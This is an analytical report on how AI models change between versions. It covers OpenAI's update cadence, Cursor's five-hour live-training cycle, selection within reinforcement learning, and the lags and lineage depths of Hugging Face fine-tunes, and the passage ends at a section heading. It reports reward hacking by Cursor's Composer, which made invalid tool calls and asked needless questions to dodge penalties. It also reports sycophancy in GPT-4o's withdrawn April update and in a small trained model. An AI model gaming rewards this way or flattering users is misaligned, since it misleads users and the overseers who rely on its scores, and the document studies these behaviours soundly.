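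OpenAI has continued to update models without renaming them. From the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to that of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, it gave ChatGPT's fast-answering model three new names, one every 69 days on average. It also updated that model under the same name on 3 October and 10 February, and including those updates cuts the average gap to 42 days. It updated GPT-5.3 Instant 13 days after launch, again without renaming it. OpenAI said it had trained the October version to recognise signs of distress, so that version's weights certainly changed. For the February and March updates, it described only improvements in style and tone.

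### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o lasted about four days. OpenAI's unusually detailed account of it shows how a company chooses between versions of a deployed model.

OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments to this process separately and combine them in a single candidate model.

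The April candidate combined changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. This resembles epistasis in genetics, where the effect of one gene can depend on which others are present, so tests of single genes can mislead.

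Before the launch, automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have quantified their concern, and it went with the A/B results.

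The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted within days that it "glazes too much". Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. In a first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

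The A/B test compared the right two models, but it measured whether people liked the answers at the time, which was the wrong standard because it favours flattery. A larger test of the same kind might have given OpenAI even more confidence in the model. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and try some versions on volunteers first.

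A developer can withdraw a version of a model even if the public hasn't complained about it. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its small reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The version was meant to improve the length of the model's responses.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI's updates arrive weeks apart. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described a much faster process in March 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is an agent, which means that it reads files, runs commands and edits code in several steps to finish a task. Cursor trains it partly on the reactions of the people using it:

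1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over interactions that amount to billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
2. Cursor turns those responses into rewards. An edit that the user keeps is a good sign, for instance, and an annoyed follow-up message is a bad one.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights in light of the rewards, and applies the changes.
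4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and users' responses to it supply the data for the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can deploy up to four or five checkpoints a day. It moves this quickly mainly to keep the training "on-policy", which means that the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. With old data, Cursor would be correcting the behaviour of a model it had already replaced. Jackson and colleagues also warn that off-policy training makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

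Other considerations favour a slower cycle. User reactions are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor's training infrastructure, compared this with simulated training. A model in simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which makes it easy to tell good attempts from poor ones, but a real user's request yields only one attempt. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in the same interview that the team was trying to shorten the cycle for now but would have to lengthen it later. Users currently react within an hour of most edits, but feedback on an agent that works alone for several hours will arrive much later.

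Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small, fast model that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Programmers accept or ignore each suggestion almost immediately, so Tab's feedback should allow an even shorter cycle than Composer's.

An A/B test of Composer 1.5 showed modest improvements. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't state how many cycles produced these gains, so the improvement per cycle is unknown and could be tiny. A checkpoint only has to avoid a significant regression to replace its parent, and many may have been no better than the ones they replaced.

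Live training also gave Composer new opportunities for reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

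The second case was harder to spot because asking a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing code. The reward didn't penalise asking too many questions, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

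Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, since real users are more likely than a benchmark to penalize it. That is plausible for code, where users either keep an edit or remove it. The argument is weaker for GPT-4o, whose users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers. Live feedback protects against a bad trait only if users dislike it and the reward reflects that.

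Cassano also said that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people have to use a model before they can give feedback on it, and they won't use a bad one. Cursor therefore first teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation.

### Is a five-hour checkpoint a generation?

There is a good case for counting each deployed checkpoint as a generation. Unlike a checkpoint that a training program saves automatically and nobody uses, it starts from its parent's weights, reaches the public, and replaces its parent after passing a test it could have failed. If one checkpoint goes live at noon and its successor at 5 p.m., the parent is five hours old when its offspring is born. The choice among biology's measures of generation time hardly matters here, because each checkpoint has one offspring. The population therefore stays the same size, and the cohort mean and the growing-population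 mean are both five hours.

The argument against counting Cursor's cycle as a selection round is that selection needs several variants, and the cycle produces only one. Training adjusts a single model in the direction the rewards indicate, and the test then checks that the result isn't noticeably worse. The closest biological equivalent is purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations but does not select for new advantages.

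The interval between updates is also partly an engineering choice. Suppose Cursor collected twice as much data for each update and deployed every ten hours, with each update moving the weights twice as far. The number of generations would halve, yet Composer might improve just as much over a month. Counting every saved checkpoint as a birth has the same problem in a more severe form.

A deployed checkpoint is best counted as a generation but not as a full selection round. GPT-4o's April update was closer to a selection round than to a generation. OpenAI tested many candidate changes before combining them, which involves choosing among variants, but the resulting model may not have descended from the version it replaced.

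Another limitation of Composer's five-hour generations is that their line ends when Cursor moves to a new base model. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 rather than from Composer 1.5's weights, so Composer 2 did not inherit any weight changes from Composer 1.5's live training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, and Cursor was already training new models from scratch. Later models can reuse the training recipe, including the repaired rewards, but on a family tree drawn by copied weights, the five-hour generations are a side branch.

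### Selection inside a training run

A training step produces only one new model, but it involves variation, comparison and retention on a very small scale, among answers instead of organisms. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

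Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the likeness is mathematically exact. They derived the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next, for a single training step:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω·Δs)

- s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't.
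- T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give, and ΔT is its change in one step.
- ω is the probability of an answer after the step divided by its probability before.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely.
- E is the average over the model's answers before the step.

The first term measures selection, and the second measures any change in the score of an unchanged answer. The second term is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because they don't depend on which checkpoint wrote the answer.

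Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step makes each of those answers 10% more likely. Flattering answers then make up 44% of the total. The covariance is the average of ω·s minus the average of ω times the average of s, or 0.44 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04, which equals the increase. The equation doesn't depend on why the answers became more likely. If flattering answers are also more accurate, a reward for accuracy alone will make flattery more common. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

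They tested the idea on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer suggested by another person, and rewarded it only for correct answers. To measure sycophancy, they changed which wrong answer the hint suggested and checked whether the model's choice changed to match. Over 100 training steps, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured change. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. Sycophancy itself helped the model earn the reward in this experiment, since copying a hint that is often right is an easy way to answer correctly. Still, the result shows that a trait can become dominant within one short run even though nobody chose to reward it.

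The variation that reinforcement learning works on comes largely from earlier training. In the experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), it selected among strategies the model had learned in pretraining, sometimes using different strategies for different problems. At times, improving a strategy also contributed to the gains, but less than selection did. Soubki and colleagues' equation implies that selection cannot amplify a trait that appears in none of a model's answers.

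In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues study which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They hope such measurements will help researchers test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about what will earn reward and pursues that. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is plausible, because a coding trick helps only with coding, while seeking reward helps on every task. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate by the end. The boundary is close to a straight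 line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A toy model can't establish how common reward-seeking is in real systems, but it shows that the variety of training tasks can matter as well as the number of steps.

Selection of this kind can run much faster than deployment. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dzhulgakov said that a training step in Composer's simulated environments takes 5 to 15 minutes. Cursor needs five hours to deploy a new checkpoint to users, which is enough time for 20 to 60 such steps.

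## How soon do community fine-tunes follow an open base model?

The first derivatives of a popular open model appear within days of its release, and developers keep making them for a year or more. The typical lag is probably measured in months, but the main studies of fine-tuning on Hugging Face don't report a median, so any single figure rests on assumptions. A small fine-tuning run takes only minutes or hours, so most of the lag is time that people spend on other things.

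### How long a training run takes

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training an adapter takes about four, because the program doesn't compute changes to the frozen weights. Suppose a base model has 8 billion weights and a small dataset has 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. One pass over the data takes 4 × 8 billion × 10 million operations, or 3.2 × 10^17. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second finishes in 13 minutes, and a gaming card an eighth as fast takes just under two hours.

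Larger fine-tuning runs still fit into a day. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of releases on Hugging Face in June and July 2026, describes Qwythos-9B, a model that a developer called Empero trained on 500 million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable. If Empero trained all 9 billion weights and made one pass through the data, training took 2.7 × 10^19 operations, which is about 19 hours on one data-centre chip or two and a half hours on eight.

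These estimates cover only the training run. They leave out the time a developer takes to notice the new base model, decide to fine-tune it, collect data, repeat failed runs and test the result. Hugging Face shows when the fine-tune was uploaded, but not when any of these steps happened. If a fine-tune appears 60 days after its base model and the training took two hours, training accounts for about 0.1% of the lag.

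Qwythos also sets an upper limit on how long a trait needs to spread by distillation. Anthropic first released a Fable model on 9 June 2026, and the survey dates from 16 July. Qwythos, which was trained partly on Fable's output, was therefore public within 37 days, even though nobody outside Anthropic had Fable's weights.

### The first derivative

The lag to a base model's first derivative can be zero. When Thinking Machines released its open model Inkling on 14 July 2026, it published a 4-bit version of the weights the same day. Tencent released Hy3 on 2 July and followed it with official quantizations within eleven days, according to *Four weeks of open weights*. Neither case involved new training or anyone outside the company, so these lags measure how developers package their own models rather than how fast a community responds.

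The best evidence on community fine-tunes is older. In *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025) collected models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked them by their average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each popular base model, they plotted every fine-tune that set a new best score against the number of days since the base model's release. Fine-tuning had improved Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, by more than 10% within a few days. Across the base models they studied, the community seemed to use up most of the effective approaches in about a month, and gains continued more slowly after that.

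Part of this slowdown would occur even if nobody ran out of ideas, because the chart shows only record scores. If every fine-tune's score were a random draw from the same distribution, the second would have a one in two chance of setting a record, the tenth one in ten, and the hundredth one in a hundred. Vake and colleagues partly accounted for this by dividing the gains by the logarithm of the number of derivatives. Even so, the one-month figure better indicates when records become rare than when fine-tuning stops being useful.

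The month when improvement levelled off also varied a good deal between base models. Fine-tunes of Mistral 7B and the first Llama kept improving for much longer than those of Llama 3 and gained about 15%. Fine-tuning hardly improved Microsoft's Phi-3, possibly because Microsoft had already tuned it about as far as it would go.

The leaderboard sample overrepresents fast, ambitious developers. People submitted models they thought could compete, and about half of the models came from 200 of the 1,829 authors. Vake and colleagues also excluded merges from the comparison because they couldn't tell which parent to credit. Their result is best read as describing a past period, when a hobbyist could top a public ranking with a week's work on a new Llama.

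When a popular developer released a new model, much of the experimentation moved to it, which affects how long people keep fine-tuning an older base model. New Llama and Mistral models caused the largest shifts, while Gemma and Phi models drew much less attention.

### Early fine-tunes get more likes

A developer who wants recognition has a reason to hurry. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and followed their derivatives for 365 days. They dropped any derivative with fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads, as probable spam or automated output. This left 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models, or 83 for each base model on average. They then estimated how the number of likes depended on timing:

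log(likes) = a − 0.0011·(lag in days) − 0.0665·log(rivals) + 0.2988·log(own downloads) + 0.0597·log(base model's downloads)

Here "rivals" is the number of derivatives of the same base model released in the same week, and a is a constant that depends on the month the base model was released.

Each day of delay goes with a drop of 0.0011 in the natural logarithm of likes, so a fine-tune released 100 days later gets about 10% fewer likes (e^(−0.11) ≈ 0.896), and one released a year later gets about a third fewer. Having twice as many rivals in the release week goes with 4.5% fewer likes, about the same loss as from 42 days of delay. If these relationships are causal, waiting a week to avoid a rush is worthwhile, because the delay reduces likes by less than 1%.

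They may not be fully causal, because likes accumulate over time and Liu and colleagues took all their counts on 3 February 2026. A fine-tune released a week after its base model therefore had almost a year longer to collect likes than one released on day 365. The equation compares derivatives with equal downloads, which removes some, but perhaps not all, of this advantage. Among derivatives of base models from the same month, a longer lag means less time on the site almost by definition, so their effects are hard to separate in the data.

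Still, a base model can draw most of its attention early. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected over 13,000 likes in its first month and nearly 19,000 in a little under three months. A fine-tune released in the first month can share that attention, which has mostly passed by the fourth.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that likes don't measure quality. They borrowed their framework from a study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who found that teams racing to publish protein structures finished the most promising projects faster and did them worse. Hill and Stein had objective measures of each structure's quality, and in their setting more time allows better work. If the same were true of fine-tunes and likes tracked quality, fine-tunes released after a longer lag should have received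 more likes, but they received fewer. *Racing to Release* therefore shows that fine-tuners have an incentive to rush, but not that rushing makes their models worse.

One sentence in the paper's results also mistakenly links earlier release to a stronger penalty in likes. The coefficient and the abstract both link the penalty to later release.

### The missing median

Liu and colleagues had the lag of every derivative in their sample but published only how it related to likes. The closest published figures are for apps. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) measured the time from a model's creation to the creation of the Spaces that use it. Spaces are small applications hosted on Hugging Face, such as a page for trying out an image generator. Both the median lag and the spread rose with the year the Space was created.

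The median would rise even if every model attracted apps on an unchanged schedule, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people have become slower. Hugging Face's creation dates are only reliable from March 2022, so by that record an app built at the end of 2022 could use a model at most ten months old, while an app built in 2026 can use one that is four years old. Measuring backwards from the offspring gives the age of today's parents, much as the growing-population mean does for animals, and that age depends on how many old models are available.

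*Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* also looked forwards, measuring the share of models from each period that entered a Space within 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Models from earlier periods were more likely to enter one within each window. This forward comparison is the fairer one, and the same method would work for fine-tunes. It would involve counting each base model's fine-tunes within a fixed window, separately from its quantizations, and then calculating the median lag.

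### An adoption curve as a birth schedule

Without a published median, the next best thing is a formula for how a base model's offspring accumulate. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, adapted one that Wang, Song and Barabási had devised for citations of scientific papers:

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- c(t) is the number of fine-tunes a base model has t months after its release.
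- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half when ln t equals μ.
- μ, the immediacy, sets how soon interest arrives.
- σ, the longevity, sets how widely interest spreads over time.
- λ, the relative fitness, sets how attractive the base model is compared with others.
- m is a scaling constant. The citation study used 30, and Bhandari and colleagues used 1.

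The formula is easier to understand as a rate. Differentiating it gives the number of new fine-tunes per month:

dc/dt = λ·(c(t) + m)·p(t)

where p(t) is the slope of the Φ term at time t. A base model gains offspring faster if it is attractive, if it already has many, and if it is at the age when interest peaks. The middle factor is a snowball effect. Developers prefer a base model that others have already worked with, for which tools and advice are easy to find.

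Dividing c(t) by the total the base model eventually reaches, m(e^λ − 1), gives its birth schedule, the share of all its offspring that have arrived by age t. The median lag is the age at which that share is one half. When λ is small, e^(λΦ) − 1 is almost equal to λΦ, so the share is approximately Φ. The lags then approximately follow a lognormal distribution with median e^μ and mean e^(μ + σ²/2). For μ = ln 2 and σ = 1, the median is 2 months and the mean is 2 × e^0.5, or about 3.3 months.

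Unfortunately, a small λ can't describe a popular base model. With m set to 1, the eventual total is e^λ − 1, which is less than one fine-tune for any λ below 0.69. Larger values bring in the snowball effect, and the lags change a great deal even if μ and σ stay the same:

| Fitness λ | Fine-tunes in the end | First fine-tune | Median lag | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Fewer than 1 | – | 2.0 months | 3.3 months |
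| 3 | 19 | Day 29 | 4.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 7 | 1,096 | Day 17 | 7.3 months | 9.3 months |

The values of λ, μ and σ here are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula. As a base model becomes more popular, its first fine-tune arrives sooner and its median fine-tune arrives later. An early first fine-tune is therefore poor evidence of a short generation time, since it may only reflect how many people were interested in the base model.

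The median also depends on the length of the observation period. In the last row, 23% of the fine-tunes arrive after the first year. Stopping at 365 days, as Liu and colleagues did, would exclude them and lower the median from 7.3 months to 6.0.

### Where the fits break down

Bhandari and colleagues fitted the curve to monthly counts of fine-tunes for the 50 base models that had the most. They identified fine-tunes by tags and names, which misses some. They concluded that the curve described most models well. It fits the months they observed but is nearly useless for estimating a median lag.

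The fitting failed for ten of the 50 base models, and their rows are marked as failures. All ten, among them Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came out between July and September 2024, so the data covered only their first few months. For another ten, the estimated fitness is above 30,000, which would mean the curve levels off at a number of fine-tunes with more than 13,000 digits.

Even an ordinary-looking fit can imply absurd results. Llama 3 8B has a fitness of 15.2, a longevity of 11.6 and an immediacy close to zero. Those values imply that it will eventually have about 4.2 million fine-tunes, more than the number of public models now on Hugging Face, and that the first half will take about 26 million years to arrive. First-year data can look the same whether the count is quickly approaching a modest total or taking millions of years to approach an enormous one. The fitting procedure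 can't distinguish these cases, and the median lag depends entirely on which is right.

Only three of the 50 fits put the halfway point within five years. They imply a median lag of about 8 months for OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, 10 months for the image classifier ResNet-50, and 20 months for Google's Flan-T5 base. All three were on Hugging Face by the end of 2022, which gave Bhandari and colleagues more than two years of data for each. These are the closest figures to measured medians for fine-tunes, and they are much longer than the month in which Vake and colleagues saw most of the benchmark gains. But three old models are weak evidence for a general figure. Hugging Face also grew quickly over those years, so more people were available to fine-tune an old model in its second year than in its first.

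Vake's figure of one month and these longer medians can both be right. The developers who compete for records start immediately and soon find what works. Others pick a base model when they need one. For example, a company that wants to sort its support emails in November might fine-tune a model released in March because it is the best one for the job.

### How many derivatives arrive each day

The current pace of new derivatives is easier to state than their lag behind the base model. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day throughout the first seven months of the year. At the middle of that range, more than a quarter of all Qwen derivatives were less than seven months old. 凤凰网 reported that the total had passed 170,000 by the autumn report, so at least 150 a day had been added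 since the end of July.

For comparison, the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the same seven months, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial news article about the summer report. That is a net gain of about 2,500 a day. About 86% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so most models attract very little notice.

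The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's figure. Many of the derivatives Hugging Face counts may not be fine-tunes. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of the summer report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If Hugging Face's total includes all of them, they make up 19% of it. Conversions need no training data, so they probably follow a release faster than fine-tunes do. The median lag for all derivatives would then be shorter than the median for fine-tunes alone.

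Hugging Face interpreted the steady daily flow of Qwen fine-tunes as a sign that developers don't fine-tune only when a new version comes out. That would fit with long lags, but short lags could also produce a steady flow. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models. If each set off a month-long burst of fine-tuning, the bursts would overlap and the daily total could still look smooth. An average per base model wouldn't help much, because fine-tunes are so unevenly distributed. In Bhandari and colleagues' data, 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes.

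Converting the daily rate of new derivatives into an interval is even more misleading. At 195 a day, a new derivative appears about every seven minutes, but this interval doesn't measure generation time, because the parent of a derivative uploaded today may be a week old or three years old. Like the pooled release gaps of the frontier laboratories, the interval also shrinks as more people join in.

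Automation could shorten the lag between a base model's release and its community fine-tunes. In September 2026, the programs that AI agents use to connect to Hugging Face created about one in seven new repositories there, counting datasets and Spaces as well as models. So far, this is evidence only that agents upload repositories. But the training run is already short, and most of the remaining delay comes from noticing a new base model, preparing data and deciding to begin. An agent with a standing instruction to fine-tune every new Qwen release could publish the result the same day.

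## How many generations deep are open-model family trees, and how reliable are the records?

Nearly four in five recorded fine-tunes on Hugging Face were made directly from the model at the root of their family tree, while a few lineages are almost 40 generations deep. Both findings depend on what uploaders chose to record about their models' parents. Gaps in those records distort both the number of generations and the measured time between them.

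### Most fine-tunes are one step from the root

In their snapshot of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 parent–child pairs, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four, using only links that uploaders had labelled as fine-tuning. They left out merges, so no model in the count has two parents and each three-generation chain ends in a different fine-tune. Subtracting each count from the one before gives the number of fine-tunes at each depth.

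| Steps below the root | Fine-tunes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,150 | 79% |
| 2 | 29,957 | 16% |
| 3 or more | 10,965 | 6% |

In the same counts, the parent is itself a fine-tune in 40,922 of the 191,072 pairs, so the average fine-tune has only 0.21 recorded offspring. This is an estimate of R0, the net reproductive rate, and is far below 1. The figure should rise somewhat, because recent fine-tunes have had little time to reproduce. But if it stayed close to this rate, the lines would die out if companies stopped supplying new base models.

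Those offspring come from very few parents. Based on the number of sibling pairs in the data, a fine-tune with a recorded grandparent has 579 siblings on average, so the share of fine-tunes with any offspring must be far below 21%. Many of these parents are probably companies' own instruction-tuned models, which are base models further trained to follow requests.

IBM's Granite 3.1 family was just as lopsided. It had 147 members over five generations, and 128 of them descended from the only two direct offspring that had offspring of their own. Most of the family was therefore at least two steps from the root, partly because the tree included adapters and quantizations as well as fine-tunes.

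A company's own fine-tune can also shorten the measured generation time. If a company releases a base model and an instruction-tuned version on the same day, and an outsider fine-tunes the instruction-tuned version 60 days later, the two steps last 0 and 60 days, so the mean generation time is 30 days.

The table above somewhat overstates the share of first-generation models because the count leaves out the links from merges and quantized copies to earlier models. A fine-tune of a merge or quantized copy therefore appears as one step from a root.

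### How fast the deepest lines grew

In *HuggingGraph*, Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) mapped Hugging Face as of 30 June 2025, including adapters, quantizations and merges. They started from each popular base model and traced its descendants one level at a time until they found no more. All the steps in the deepest line had to fit between the base model's release and the snapshot, so the number of levels limits how long the average step can have been.

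The release months below come from *The ATOM Report*. The last column counts from the first day of each release month, so its values are slight overestimates.

| Base model | Released | Levels below it | Longest possible average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | April 2024 | 34 | 13 days |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 25 | 15 days |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 21 | 22 days |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 15 | 20 days |
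| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 11 | 27 days |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 8 | 38 days |

At least one line descending from Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged a new generation every two weeks or faster while it lasted. This pace is a poor guide to the typical line, because a model can have thousands of descendants (Llama 3.1 8B had 7,544), and the deepest of so many lines will nearly always have unusually short steps.

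Some of the deepest lineages are also doubtful records of ancestry. The deepest model, command-r-1-layer, has 39 fine-tunes above it, which fits the nearly 40 generations that Laufer and colleagues found. Three other models among the ten with the longest ancestries are named clinical_259k, clinical_260k and clinical_300k, and all descend from clinical_180K. The numbers look like points in a training run. If so, the uploader listed each checkpoint of one run as the parent of the next.

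Another model in the top ten, LeoPARD-0.8.1, has 16 ancestors, 13 of which are quantizations. Quantizations rarely have offspring, but someone evidently kept compressing and reusing the models in this lineage.

### Merges have no single depth

If a developer merges a model one generation below the base model with another six generations below it, the merged model can correctly be counted as two generations deep, through the first parent, or seven, through the second.

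Researchers use different rules to decide a merge's depth. Rahman and colleagues searched level by level, which gives a merge the depth of its shortest route. Laufer and colleagues kept only the first parent listed for each merge when they calculated depth. This makes the tree easy to draw, but listing the same two parents in the opposite order can change the depth of the merge and all its descendants.

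Merges were only 4% of the models in Rahman's map, but 22% of the descendants of Llama 3.1 8B and 62% of the descendants of Llama 3.1 70B. (The categories overlap a little, so the counts by type add up to more than the total.) The choice of route therefore matters most in the big Llama families, which also contain some of the deepest lines. A merge needs no training, so a hobbyist can merge the results of earlier merges several times in an afternoon, adding a generation each time.

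Averaging parents' ages over all parent–offspring links avoids the choice of route altogether.

### How much changes in one step

Sibling fine-tunes on Hugging Face resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which indicates that they tend to change in similar ways. If a parent has ten traits and each offspring changes two at random, an offspring shares eight traits with its parent but only about six with a sibling, because the siblings have usually changed different ones. If every offspring makes the same two changes, each still shares eight traits with the parent, but siblings share all ten.

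Laufer and colleagues found that parent and offspring had different licences in 15% of pairs and different tasks, such as translation or text generation, in 23%. They arranged the 20 most common licences in an order, with restrictive company licences near the start and permissive ones later, and 84% of all licence changes moved forward in that order. In the equivalent order for tasks, 95% of changes moved forward. Offspring also listed fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parent's.

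Multiplying these rates by the number of generations would be a mistake because some changes can happen only once. After a model that supports 30 languages becomes English-only, its descendants can't repeat the change. Most recorded fine-tunes are one step from the root, so the averages largely describe the change from a general-purpose model to its first specialised descendants. Models may change much less in later steps.

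### Which gaps in the records matter

Uploaders to Hugging Face don't have to name a model's parent, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* points out that the site has no way to check the parent they name. Estimates of how many models list a parent vary widely. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, an undated tool on the site, found a named base model for 37.6% of about 889,000 models, while Rahman and colleagues found that only 2.8% of 1.8 million models provided a model tree.

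The two figures are closer than they look. Rahman's group filled gaps using the site's listing pages and phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" in the documentation, and found about 306,000 derivatives, or 17% of all models. They also reported that around 550,000 models had no information beyond a name and that nearly 400,000 more were empty. Without those models, the share of derivatives rises to about 36%, close to Librarian Bots' figure. A missing parent isn't always an omission, because some models were trained from random weights.

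The kind of gap is what matters for generation time. In a chain of three models released on days 0, 10 and 20, each made from the one before, the true mean step is 10 days.

| What happens to the record | Recorded steps (days) | Mean (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 10, 10 | 10 |
| The last model names no parent | 10 | 10 |
| The last model names the first as its parent | 10, 20 | 15 |
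| The middle model is missing, and the last names the first | 20 | 20 |
| Someone makes a same-day copy of the first model, and the middle model names the copy | 0, 10, 10 | 6.7 |

A blank parent field reduces the recorded depth but needn't bias the length of a step. The mean stays right as long as models with blank fields had parents of about the same age as the others. Skipping a generation does bias it, always upwards. If the true step is g days and a share q of the models in a long chain is missing at random, with each remaining model linked to its nearest remaining ancestor, then

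recorded step = g / (1 − q)

because the same stretch of time now contains fewer steps. With half the models missing, the recorded generation time is twice the true one.

Models also disappear from the site after they are uploaded. Over three weeks from 25 June 2025, Rahman and colleagues saw about 3,843 additions and 779 deletions a day, or roughly one deletion for every five uploads. A deleted model's offspring may still list it as their parent, but its own date and parent are no longer on the site.

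Skipped generations also occur at the top of the tree. Rahman's list of base models includes both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, although Meta made the Instruct model by training Llama 3 8B further. Every lineage descending from the Instruct model is therefore one generation deeper than recorded.

Copies cause the opposite error, making family trees look deeper than they are. According to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives on the site is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may correctly name the copy as the parent, and the record then shows two generations for one round of training. Unsloth's quantizations are also an exception to the rule that quantizations have few offspring, and a study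 that removes all quantizations would cut their fine-tunes off from Qwen.

### Dates and spam

Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to everything already on the site. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, so a BERT fine-tune uploaded on 2 March 2023 appears to have a one-year-old parent, although BERT was more than four years old by then. If parent and offspring were both uploaded before 2 March 2022, the recorded gap between them is zero. Both errors make generation time look shorter than it was, so a study of it should start with base models uploaded after that date.

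A model's last-modified date is no substitute. In the dataset accompanying *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), the earliest such date is in October 2012, about four years before Hugging Face existed.

Spam can look like a surge in new models. *The ATOM Report* counted derivatives only if they named one of about 1,500 well-known models as their parent and had more than five lifetime downloads, and it excluded copies in formats for running models on a personal computer. Its counts still spike in June 2024, and the report attributes most of that spike to spam. A higher download threshold would remove more spam, but it would also remove recent fine-tunes that people haven't had time to find, which would distort comparisons between older and newer models.

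### Why counts of Qwen's derivatives differ by a factor of two

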